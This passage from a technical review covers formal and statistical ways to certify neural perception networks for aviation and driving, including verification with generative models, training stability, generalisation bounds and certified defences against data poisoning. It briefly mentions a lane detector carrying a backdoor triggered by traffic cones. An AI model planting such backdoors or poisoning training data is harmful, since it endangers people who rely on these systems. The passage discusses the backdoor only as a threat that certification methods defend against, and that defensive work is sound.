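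Neither check guarantees that the proof holds for real images, because a perception network may react strongly to a small difference between a real image and the nearest generated one. The proof could allow for this by also covering every image within a fixed pixel distance of a generated one, which Katz and colleagues leave to future work. If that distance were large enough to cover each of 300 newly drawn images, one could be 95% confident that the proof covers at least 99% of images. The new images would have to come from the real camera, but all the images in the study came from a simulator and showed the same 200 metres of runway.

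Another weakness of a GAN is that its latents have no physical meaning. Katz and colleagues restricted them to values between −0.8 and 0.8 because the images became distorted near the limits of −1 and 1, but it is unknown which weather or light that range represents. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) therefore train a generator whose latents are measured conditions, such as the lighting. The generator learns to reproduce images that a simulator rendered under known conditions. The position determines the geometry of the image, while the latents rescale and shift whole channels. An engineer can then tell which conditions a proof covers.

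The new generators are smaller than the GANs and produce images closer to the simulator's. On images not used in training, a taxiing generator with 50,000 parameters had a structural similarity score of 0.867 (1 means identical), compared with 0.855 for a GAN with 2.76 million. For a car braking for an obstacle, a generator with 29,000 parameters scored 0.823 on colour images, compared with 0.489 for a GAN with 3.86 million. The smaller colour generator still had a root-mean-square error of 0.118, which is at least 15 brightness steps per value.

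For the braking car, Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. They compared their verification procedure with that of Cai, Fan and Bak:

| Generator | Verification by | Proved safe | Refuted | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
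| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New generator, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A refuted cell contains at least one start from which the car hits the obstacle. No controller could avoid most of these crashes. Full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from the highest speed, and in about 32% of all starting states the car is too close to the obstacle to stop in time.

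More than half of the proofs in the second row came from working backwards. Bounds on the car's future states widen with every step, so the procedure follows them only part of the way and then computes the set of states from which a crash is still possible. If that set does not overlap with the bounds, the cell is safe. In the third row, the procedure had not yet tried 1,822 of the undecided cells.

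The colour result also required a simpler perception network. In 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells with a convolutional network but only 10 with the benchmark's original attention network, although the attention network estimated distances more than twice as accurately. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and all their images come from a simulator.

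### Rain, glare and new objects

Rain on a lens takes many parameters to describe, because each drop has its own position, size and shape and bends the light from the scene behind it. A generator with a weather latent that only rescales channels can make the whole image darker or paler, but it can hardly place a drop over the start of the runway. Glare depends on the sun's position, the lens and the dirt on it. An optical model could describe glare with a few numbers, but the proof would then depend on that model. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work, and Durand and colleagues name lens flare and snow among the changes that their geometric formulas do not cover.

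New objects are even harder to specify. An engineer can paste a picture of a deer onto the runway and let its position and size vary, which adds three numbers to the input. A proof would cover that deer in that pose, but not a fox, a fuel truck or the same deer lying down. The output condition may also have to change, because the correct response to an obstacle differs from the correct response to an empty runway. Engineers cannot define a perturbation set for objects that nobody has listed.

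## Checking the stability of the training process

A developer who adds a few hundred photographs of deer on runways and retrains gets a new network, and none of the proofs about the old network apply to it. The stability of the learning algorithm determines how much the network's outputs change, and how much damage a few wrong labels, an unlucky random seed or a tampered image could have done to the original network.

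### Uniform stability

Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced the standard definition, uniform stability, in 2002. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use a version that allows for randomness in training. Where the earlier formula for a stable algorithm compared the outputs of $f_S$ and $f_{S'}$, this one compares their losses. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if

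$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(f_S,z)-\ell(f_{S'},z)\big]\le\beta$$

for all training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one image, and every labelled image $z$. Here $\ell$ is the loss, and the average $\mathbb E$ runs over the random choices in training, such as the order of the images. The expected generalisation gap, measured in loss, is then at most $\beta$ too.

Hardt and colleagues calculate $\beta$ for stochastic gradient descent, which picks one of the $n$ training images at each step $t$ and moves the weights by $\alpha_t$ times the gradient of that image's loss. They assume that the loss is convex in the weights, that no gradient is longer than $L$, and that the gradient changes by at most $s$ times the change in the weights. ($L$ is a Lipschitz constant, but for changes to the weights, not the image.)

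Suppose the algorithm runs on $S$ and $S'$ with the same random choices. It picks the image that differs with probability $1/n$. Each set of weights then moves by at most $\alpha_tL$, so the distance between them grows by at most $2\alpha_tL$. In all other steps both runs use the same image, and if the loss is convex and $\alpha_t\le 2/s$, such a step never increases the distance. Adding up the steps and multiplying by $L$, to convert a distance between weights into a difference in loss, gives

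$$\beta\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t .$$

With $L=1$, a step size of 0.01, and 50,000 steps on 50,000 images, the step sizes add up to 500 and the bound is $2\times500/50{,}000=0.02$. Training ten times as long raises it to 0.2. If the loss also curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\gamma$, for instance because of a penalty on large weights, the bound is $2L^2/(\gamma n)$ however long training lasts. For $\gamma=0.01$, that is 0.004.

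Since $\beta$ limits an average over training runs, a value of 0.02 still allows one replaced image to raise a loss by 1 in one run out of fifty.

### What changes for deep networks

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights. For example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $|x|$ exactly, and still does if its two units are swapped. If the loss were convex, averaging the two sets of weights would give a network at least as good. But the input weights are 1 and −1 in one network and −1 and 1 in the other, so they average to 0, and the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

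The other assumptions fail as well. A ReLU's gradient jumps where its input crosses zero, so no finite $s$ exists. No fixed $L$ exists either, because the gradient for one layer's weights contains the weights of later layers, which can be arbitrarily large. Clipping long gradients, a common practice, at least limits how far each step can go. The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent, whereas many developers use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses that case.

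Hardt and colleagues have a second bound that does without convexity but still needs finite $L$ and $s$. It requires losses between 0 and 1 and step sizes that never increase and stay below $c/t$ for some constant $c$:

$$\beta\le\frac{1+1/(sc)}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac{1}{sc+1}}\,T^{\frac{sc}{sc+1}} .$$

The steps have to shrink because, without convexity, each one can multiply the distance between the two sets of weights by $1+\alpha_ts$. With $s=1$ and a constant step size of 0.01, 50,000 steps could enlarge an early difference by a factor of about $10^{216}$. With shrinking steps, training usually takes thousands of steps before it first uses the replaced image, and the remaining steps are too short to enlarge the difference much.

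For 50,000 images and $L=c=s=1$, the bound is 0.013 after one pass through the data and 0.04 after ten. With $s=100$, it is 0.91 after one pass and 8.9 after ten. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, the first of these values is almost uninformative and the second is vacuous. Real training schedules also often break the rule on step sizes. For example, Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained a ResNet-50 with a step size that rose from 0.05 to 1 during the first 30% of training and then fell to 0.0005.

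The theory still gives useful reasons to use more data, train for less time, and penalise large weights, but it does not produce a number that an assessor could accept for a deep vision network.

### Retraining and comparing

In the executive summary of EASA's *MLEAP Final report*, the MLEAP Consortium recommends statistical methods for measuring the stability of the training algorithm. It considers formal methods unsuitable because the algorithm is "still probably too large", and it also rejects what it calls empirical methods, such as field trials and expert judgement of outputs. For stability and robustness as a whole, it advises combining several techniques.

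The obvious statistical check is to train the network several times and compare the results. Some runs should change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images. Others should change the data, either by sampling a new training set of the same size from the old one with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the images, or by removing a tenth of the data. For the runway camera, the removed data should be whole landings or airports, because removing random frames would leave nearly identical ones in the training set.

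Average accuracy can hide large differences between the networks. Suppose two networks that answer "runway" or "no runway" are each wrong on 50 of 1,000 test images. If these are the same 50 images, the networks agree everywhere. If no image is in both groups, they disagree on 100. Engineers should therefore also measure disagreement on each image. If $n_c$ of $K$ networks choose class $c$, the share of pairs of networks that give different answers is

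$$d(x)=1-\sum_c\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{K(K-1)} .$$

If ten networks split eight to two on an image, 36% of the pairs of networks disagree. The equivalent measure for distances is the spread of the estimates on each image, and for boxes it is the IoU between the networks' boxes.

The runs that change only the seed provide a baseline. If they disagree with each other on 3% of images on average, and runs trained without one airport's images disagree with them on 3.2%, leaving out that airport has little effect overall. But if the disagreement rises to 20% on images of that airport, the network depends on having those images in its training data, and its results at airports missing from that data may be unreliable.

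A single bad run proves that the process can produce a bad network, while good runs support only a statistical claim. If 59 randomly chosen seeds all give acceptable networks, one can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of seeds do. Wang and Feizi needed 5.3 hours on one graphics card to train one network on 1.28 million ImageNet images, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At that rate, 59 runs would take 13 days.

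Retraining cannot establish uniform stability, which depends on the worst possible replacement for any training image. Removing each of the 1.28 million images in turn and retraining would take about 775 years on the same card, and would still not cover a new image designed by an attacker. Agreement between runs also does not show that the networks are correct, because they may all learn the same error if every run uses the same wrong labels.

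### Voting over networks trained on separate data

Agreement between models retrained with different seeds can mislead when someone has deliberately tampered with the training data, which is known as data poisoning. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a lane detector with a backdoor that could make it misread lane markings whenever a traffic cone is in view. Retraining on the same poisoned images with new seeds could reproduce the backdoor every time.

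*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) designs the training process to limit the effect of poisoning. It divides the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one network on each, and returns the class with the most votes. The sum of an image's pixel values determines its part, so adding or removing an image does not move any other. The seeds are fixed and each part is sorted before training, so an unchanged part always yields the same network. Adding or removing one image therefore changes at most one vote.

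Suppose 38 of 50 networks vote "runway" and 12 vote "no runway". Each changed vote can reduce the lead of 26 by two, so 13 changes can tie the vote. The result is guaranteed to survive 13 added or removed images if ties go to "runway", and 12 if they do not. Replacing an image counts as one removal and one addition, because the old and new images may belong to different parts, so the certificate covers six replacements.

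If an attacker can change only labels, each network can also learn from all the images without their labels and use labels only from its own part. The table shows how many changes Levine and Feizi could certify for at least half of the test images.

| Images | Added or removed images | Changed labels (separate method) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | over 500 | over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | over 300 |
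| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

Nine images are about 0.02% of CIFAR-10's training set. The certificate is this small because a larger one would require splitting the training set among more networks, and each would then have too few images to become accurate. This is less of a problem for digits, which networks can learn from fewer images than they need for colour photographs.

Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as the number of parts grew, which limited training time. Training 16 networks on ImageNet took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-size network, although classifying the 50,000 test images took 78 seconds instead of 14. But even a unanimous vote of 16 networks certifies a prediction against at most eight added or removed training images out of 1.28 million.

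Later methods get stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each image to train several networks, following a planned pattern, and Wang and Feizi list another method that adds a run-off between the leading classes. There may be little left to gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the individual networks learn from as few images as possible.

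A similar argument works for measurements. If 51 networks estimate the runway distance and the system returns the median, changing five networks can move the median no further than the 21st or 31st of the original estimates, ranked by size. In both cases the certificate applies to the whole group, so the aircraft has to run all the networks.

### Bounding every weight that training could reach

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) instead certify a single network trained in the ordinary way, by applying bound propagation to the training process. Every weight has a lower and an upper limit, which start out equal. At each step, the method bounds the gradient of every image in the batch (the group of images used for that step), for all weights within the current limits and all permitted changes to the data. It then updates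 each weight's limits to match. After training, it bounds the network's outputs for a given image over all weights within the final limits. If the correct class scores highest for all of these weights, no permitted change to the training data could have altered the network's answer for that image.

For example, one weight is trained with a step size of 0.1 on a batch of 100 images whose gradients are all 0.2. An attacker can replace up to five images, and clipping keeps every gradient between −1 and 1. The average gradient then lies between 0.14 and 0.24, so after one step the weight lies in an interval of width $0.1\times0.10=0.01$. If the batch has 1,000 images and the attacker can still replace only five, the width is 0.001.

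In the next step the gradients are uncertain too, because they depend on the weight. Each step adds more uncertainty, so the limits can never move closer together. The method also assumes that the attacker picks the worst images separately for each weight, which no real attacker could do. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

The experiments covered four tasks:

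| Task | Network | What training could change |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | One hidden layer of 50 units in the basic test | All weights |
| Handwritten digits, reduced to 32 features | Not stated | All weights |
| Retinal scans, normal or abnormal | Two convolutional layers (16 and 32 filters) and a layer of 100 units | Fully connected part only |
| Steering angle from a car's camera (PilotNet) | Four sizes of convolutional layer (24 to 64 filters) and layers of 100, 50 and 10 units | Fully connected part only |

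For the retinal scans, the researchers first trained the network without one rare disease, then added it in batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed the disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong, equal to 20% of the images of the new disease. When an attacker could instead alter pixel values by up to 0.02, the limit was about 500 images per batch. For the steering network, the researchers adapted a model trained on five driving videos to a sixth with difficult lighting. The guaranteed limit on its error grew with the number of steering labels that could be wrong, and strongly with the size of the label errors.

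In both camera-like tasks the convolutional layers stayed fixed, so the certificates do not cover poisoning of the data used for the first round of training. On handwritten digits with changed labels, voting always gave a better certificate than weight limits, but it used 3,000 networks. Weight limits need less computation, usually increasing training time by less than a factor of two.

The 2025 framework by Sosnin and colleagues also covers removed and substituted images. It can replace the intervals with a mixed-integer program that describes many training steps at once and so captures how the weights depend on each other. The program cannot exactly express the logarithmic loss normally used for classifiers, so the framework uses simpler losses.

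Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) encode all of training and testing as one mixed-integer program in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. This is the first method that is both sound and complete for ordinary gradient training, and it finds the worst possible attack. So far it works only for models with a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. On a task with 100 two-dimensional points, the solver found the exact worst case within an hour only when fewer than six labels could change. The faster interval methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy in all these tests, partly because the datasets were so small.

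These results support the consortium's view that formal methods cannot yet check the training of a full vision network. The methods are more promising when a developer adapts only the last layers to new data, as in the retinal and steering examples. Even then, each certificate holds for only one seed and one order of the training images. The developer still has to retrain with other seeds, and can compute new weight limits during each run.

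## Bounding the error on unseen images

After choosing a network, a developer must bound $E_{\text{out}}$, the network's expected error on images from the operational distribution. The usual method is to count errors on labelled images kept out of training. Other methods try to derive a bound from the training data or prove a limit on the error at every possible input.

### Counting errors on held-out images

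Suppose a network misclassifies $k=100$ of $n=10{,}000$ test images, each drawn independently from the operational distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the following holds with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$E_{\text{out}}\le\frac kn+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For 95% confidence, this gives a bound of 1% + 1.2% = 2.2%. The bound is loose because it allows for the largest possible sampling variation, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. At that rate, the measured error typically varies by 0.5 percentage points between test sets, compared with only 0.1 at an error rate of 1%.

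The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the largest error rate $p$ at which a test would still produce $k$ or fewer errors with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom ni p^i(1-p)^{n-i}\ge\delta .$$

In the example, the bound is 1.2%. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) note in *Bound to Disagree* that no tighter bound is possible for such a count. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for measurements, because it applies to the average of any quantity with known limits. If a developer caps each distance error at 100 metres and the errors average 3 metres over 10,000 images, the average in operation is at most 4.2 metres.

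Very low error rates need very large tests. A network with error rate $p$ passes $n$ images without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim an error rate of at most one in a million with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% for $p=10^{-6}$, so

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}}\approx3\text{ million}.$$

A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million images. If every image has to come from a different landing, an aircraft that lands ten times a day would need about 820 years to collect three million.

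### Using the test set more than once

The bound holds for a network that the developer chose without looking at the test results. If the developer tests 20 networks and keeps the best, its score may be partly due to luck. If the developer fixed the 20 candidates in advance, dividing $\delta$ by 20 corrects for this, and the bound in the example rises only from 1.18% to 1.31%. With a million candidates, it would rise to about 1.6%.

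The correction fails when test results influence the design of later networks. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 programs that label each image "runway" or "no runway" at random, and tests them on 10,000 images. The developer then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote will be right on about 60% of the test images, but on only 50% of new ones. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the vote as if it were a single network chosen in advance gives an error limit of 41%, which is too low. A valid limit, which must allow for all $2^{1000}$ votes that the test results could have produced, is 59%.

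Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantee unless the developer carefully controls these evaluations. Few developers could list every network that their test results might have led them to build, so the safest course is to set aside one test set and use it only once, on the final network.

### Frames from the same landing

Suppose the 10,000 images are 100 frames from each of 100 landings, and all 100 errors come from one landing with the sun in the lens. The binomial formula still gives an upper bound of 1.2%, but only the 100 landings are independent, and one of them contains errors. Applied to landings, the same formula gives an upper bound of 4.7% on the share that contain an error. If all landings have the same number of frames, 4.7% also bounds the average share of wrong frames.

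A common approximation for the number of independent images that $n$ frames are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per landing and $\rho$ the correlation between errors in the same landing. With $m=100$ and $\rho=0.5$, the 10,000 frames are worth 198 images. Counting whole landings is safer because nobody has to estimate $\rho$. But landings at the same airport also resemble each other, so for a claim about new airports the developer should count airports.

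### Bounds that cover every possible network

Labelled images are expensive, so developers would like to train on all of them. That leaves none for testing, and the training error is a poor guide to the error on unseen images because training picks the weights that fit the training images. A classical remedy is uniform convergence, which bounds the generalisation gap for all the networks that training could return, much as one corrects for choosing from a list of candidates.

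There are infinitely many possible weights, so the theory measures the size of the list by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$. For a network with two classes, this is the largest number of images for which some choice of weights produces every possible labelling. A standard form of the bound is

$$E_{\text{out}}\le E_{\text{in}}+\sqrt{\frac8n\Big(d\ln\frac{2en}{d}+\ln\frac4\delta\Big)} .$$

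The square root falls below 100% only with at least about 45 training images for each unit of $d$. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 11.7 million weights. If $d$ were equal to the number of weights (for deep networks it can be much larger), the bound would be uninformative without more than 500 million training images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

Better constants would not solve this problem. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that ordinary image networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly even when its labels are random. Such a network has zero training error but 90% error on new images. Any bound that covers every network of this architecture must therefore allow a gap of 90 percentage points between the two errors.

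Norm-based bounds replace the VC dimension with the size of the trained weights. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues calculated a norm-based error bound of $3.8\times10^{21}$ percent. According to the MLEAP Consortium, some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who used them to compare networks could pick the worse one.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

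PAC-Bayes bounds give up on covering all networks equally. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a prior $Q_0$, a probability distribution over weights. Training produces another distribution $Q$, the posterior, and the bound gets weaker the further $Q$ lies from $Q_0$. It applies to a randomised network, which draws new weights from $Q$ for every image. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, give the usual form:

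$$\mathrm{kl}\big(E_{\text{in}}(Q)\,\|\,E_{\text{out}}(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n} .$$

Here $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ measures how far apart two error rates are, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL does the same for two distributions. If $Q_0$ and $Q$ are Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ around the weights $w_0$ and $w$, then

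$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_0)=\frac{\|w-w_0\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} .$$

A digit classifier with one hidden layer of 600 units has about 470,000 weights. If training moves each of them by $0.15\sigma$, KL is about 5,300. With 60,000 images, a training error of 3% and 95% confidence, the bound is 16%. If the weights had not moved, the bound would be 3.3%. A larger $\sigma$ reduces KL but adds more noise to the weights, which raises the training error.

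In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed a useful error bound for networks with far more weights than training images. They trained a digit classifier in the ordinary way, then searched near its weights for the Gaussian distribution over weights that gave the lowest bound. The bound was about 17% for a network with a test error of about 2.5%. In 2021, María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced the bound to about 2.3%, with a test error of 1.4%.

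Error on colour photographs is much harder to bound. With a prior chosen without data, García-Pérez and colleagues obtained a best bound of 73.8% on CIFAR-10, for a four-layer network with only 9,946 weights. Random guessing gives 90% error. Networks with nine or more layers gave vacuous bounds. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues reached about 58% with a related bound for heavily compressed networks.

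Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) partly explain this in *Escaping Parameter Space*. When they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.01$ to the weights of a ResNet-18, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67%. Deep networks can thus tolerate only a small $\sigma$, which makes the KL divergence large.

Training the prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest gives much tighter bounds. Bazinet and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 60 or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images before turning it into a randomised network. They obtained a bound of 14.0%, against a test error of 11.3%. But the KL was only 1.6, so the last stage of training had hardly moved the weights. García-Pérez and colleagues object that, on a task as hard as CIFAR-10, this method is only a more mathematically complicated way of splitting images into training and test sets, and the small KL supports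 their objection.

### An objection to uniform convergence

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that these bounds may not be enough, however much they are refined. Their argument holds even for bounds that cover only the networks that training returns for typical training sets.

A simplified version of their example uses a linear classifier. Each input combines a weak signal, which reveals the class, with strong random noise in a million dimensions. After training on 1,000 inputs, the signal contributes 4 to the score of the correct class. The noise in a new input is unrelated to the training noise, so it contributes only about ±1, and the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise contributes about 32, because the classifier has memorised it.

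Reversing the noise in every training input changes the score to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all 1,000 wrong. Yet the reversed inputs are as likely a sample as the originals. So for almost every sample, training on the reversed version would return a classifier with an error of 100% on the original sample and close to 0% on new inputs. A bound on the gap between these two errors that holds for all such classifiers at once must therefore be close to 100%. Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network trained to distinguish two concentric spheres. They also extended the argument to PAC-Bayes bounds converted to apply to a single network.

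One weakness of the objection is that the error in the example is higher on the sample than on new inputs, whereas a safety case only needs to rule out the reverse. The example therefore does not exclude one-sided bounds, although the usual proofs limit the gap between the two errors in both directions.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Jeffrey Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) gives another reply. It proposes bounding the error of a simpler substitute for the network, for which uniform convergence does work, and then bounding the difference between the substitute's error and the network's. The objection also does not apply to a held-out test, which evaluates only one network and so does not need uniform convergence.

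### Bounds through a substitute network

Recent work turns the idea of a substitute into numbers. If $f$ is the deployed network and $h$ the substitute, $f$ can be wrong only where $h$ is wrong or the two disagree:

$$E_{\text{out}}(f)\le E_{\text{out}}(h)+P\big[f(x)\ne h(x)\big] .$$

Measuring the disagreement between a network and its substitute requires new images but no labels. Bazinet and colleagues tried several kinds of substitute for a ResNet-18. The lowest error bound, 17.4%, came from a network trained on a random part of the training set and tested on the rest.

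Göring and colleagues divide the training set into five parts and train a network on four of them. For each image in the fifth part, they find the training images with the most similar values in the last hidden layer and let their labels vote. The limit is the sum of three terms:

- the error of this vote,
- the disagreement between the vote and the network trained on four parts,
- the disagreement between that network and the deployed one on new, unlabelled images.

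For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three measured terms were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. After an allowance for sampling error, the upper limit on the error is 12.4%. The third term directly measures the stability of training, for which uniform stability theory gives no useful number in deep networks.

| CIFAR-10 network | Source | Test error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, four layers | García-Pérez and colleagues | not stated | 73.8% |
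| Compressed | Lotfi and colleagues | not stated | 58.2% |
| Randomised ResNet-18, prior trained on data | Bazinet and colleagues | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Bazinet and colleagues | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Göring and colleagues | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Göring and colleagues | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The confidence levels range from 95% to 99%. On CIFAR-100, Göring and colleagues report an upper limit of 44.6% on the error of a ResNet-50 with a test error of 19.4%, and an upper limit of 99.3% for a small vision transformer.

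These limits are still much weaker than a test-set bound. The new images in Göring's experiment were the 10,000 standard test images without their labels. With the labels, the exact binomial bound for the same ResNet-50 is below 4.7%. Even without the test labels, a developer could skip the vote and count the four-part network's errors on the fifth part, which would replace the first two terms with one smaller term. The vote is more useful for diagnosis, because it shows whether the hidden layer separates the classes well.

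The disagreement term has a practical use of its own, which Bazinet and colleagues tested on compressed text classifiers. Suppose a developer compresses the runway classifier and it then disagrees with the original on 20 of 10,000 new images. With 95% confidence, they disagree on at most 0.3% of all images, so a limit of 1.2% for the original becomes 1.5% for the compressed version. The developer needs no new labels. (Both limits hold together with 90% confidence.)

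### From robustness to generalisation

A robust network should be right on new images that closely resemble its training images. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Divide the space of labelled images into $K$ cells before seeing the training data. Suppose that whenever a new image falls into the same cell as a training image, their losses differ by at most $\epsilon$, and that no loss exceeds $M$. Then, with confidence $1-\delta$,

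$$|E_{\text{out}}-E_{\text{in}}|\le\epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The proof splits the gap into two parts. Within a cell, the loss on new images differs from the loss on training images by at most $\epsilon$. The square-root term accounts for training sets that contain too many images from some cells and too few from others.

With 50,000 images, $M=1$ and 95% confidence, the square-root term is 5.4% for 100 cells and 17% for 1,000. If each input's range is split in half, $d$ inputs give $2^d$ cells, and the bound is vacuous for 16 or more inputs. A 28 × 28 image of a digit gives $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, cells, and the runway camera's 921,600 inputs give about $10^{277{,}000}$.

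Cells spanning half the brightness range are also far too wide for any robustness proof. If a verifier has proved that the network classifies correctly everywhere within 8/255 of each training image, then $\epsilon=0$ for cells 8/255 wide. Cells of that width divide the range of each of the 3,072 entries in a small colour photograph into 32 intervals, giving about $10^{4624}$ cells.

*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) replaces $K$ with the number of cells that contain training images, multiplied by about $\ln K$. This tightens the bound greatly when the data occupy few cells, but it doesn't help with the pixel grid above, where $\ln K$ is about 10,650. With 50,000 images, the bound would be vacuous even if all of them lay in a single cell.

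Xu and Mannor also prove a version for dependent samples, such as successive states of a moving robot. It replaces the square root with a fourth root, so halving the term takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. For 100 cells and 50,000 samples, the term rises from 5.4% to at least 33%, and higher if the process continues to depend on its starting state for many steps.

*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model that generalises well need not come from a robust algorithm. The network with the narrow brightness spike is an example.

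A more recent bound that also divides the input space appears much tighter but fails a simple check. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports error limits of 30 to 56% for 30 ordinary ImageNet networks, computed from the training set. With the simplest partition, the bound adds 36.7 percentage points to every network's training error. The theorem allows the network to depend on the training set in any way, so it would also cover a program that stores all the training images with their labels and guesses on everything else. This program has zero training error, so the bound implies an error of at most 36.7% on new images. But guessing among 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated. An assessor can apply the same check to any bound that uses only the training error and the training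 images.

### Proving a limit on the error at every input

If the input space is small enough, engineers can check all of it instead of relying on a sample. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace does this. Engineers divide the input space into regions and use bound propagation to try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point in each region. Where the proof fails, they sample or generate new data and divide the region further.

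Such a proof also needs limits on the correct answer between the known data points. Suppose the correct value is 100 at the centre of a region and changes by at most 2 within it, so it stays between 98 and 102. If bound propagation shows that the network's output lies between 97 and 104, the error is at most 104 − 98 = 6, and the proof fails for an error threshold of 5. Splitting the region in half usually narrows both ranges, so the proof may succeed on each half.

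If the error is below 5 everywhere, the average error is below 5 however often each input occurs. The method is limited by the number of regions it must check. Clavière restricts it to low-dimensional, bounded inputs and reports a demonstration on one avionics function. The earlier *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Collins and others, 2020) used boxes in five dimensions to check a drone's collision avoidance, but it aimed to prove the whole system safe rather than to bound the network's error. Cutting each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 regions, which a computer can check one by one, but images have far too many inputs for this.

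An image generator could help extend the method to camera images. The generator used in the taxiing experiments has four inputs, including the aircraft's position and heading, so the correct answer is known for every image it produces. A verifier could bound the perception error over all four inputs, but the result would again cover only images the generator can produce.

### When the images change

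All the statistical bounds above assume that the images in operation come from the same distribution as the sample. Cima and colleagues call checking this an essential prerequisite for guarantees on unseen data. If the assumption fails, the error can exceed the bound. Göring and colleagues certified an error of at most 23.1% on ImageNet for a classifier that compares images using the features of a large pretrained network. Its error was 37.5% on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected by imitating ImageNet's procedure. ImageNet-V2 is smaller, so the classifier also had fewer reference images, which probably explains part of the increase. The limit of 43.0% that they report for ImageNet-V2 comes from labelled images in that set, so it is a new test and does not extend the ImageNet guarantee.

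Without any assumption about the change, no useful bound is possible, since every new image might be one that the network gets wrong. Let $E_P$ be the error under the tested distribution and $E_Q$ the error in operation. If at most a share $\eta$ of the images in operation come from conditions outside the test, and the rest still follow the tested distribution, then

$$E_Q\le(1-\eta)E_P+\eta .$$

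With a tested limit of 1.2% and $\eta=5\%$, the error in operation is at most 6.1%. If instead no kind of image is more than $w$ times as common in operation as in the test, then $E_Q\le w\,E_P$, which gives a limit of about 3.5% for $w=3$.

Developers can often avoid guessing $w$ by testing each condition separately. If only the mixture of conditions changes, the error cannot exceed the limit for the worst condition. The 100 errors in 10,000 images might be distributed as follows, with limits that hold together with 95% confidence:

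| Condition | Images | Errors | Limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 9,000 | 45 | 0.7% |
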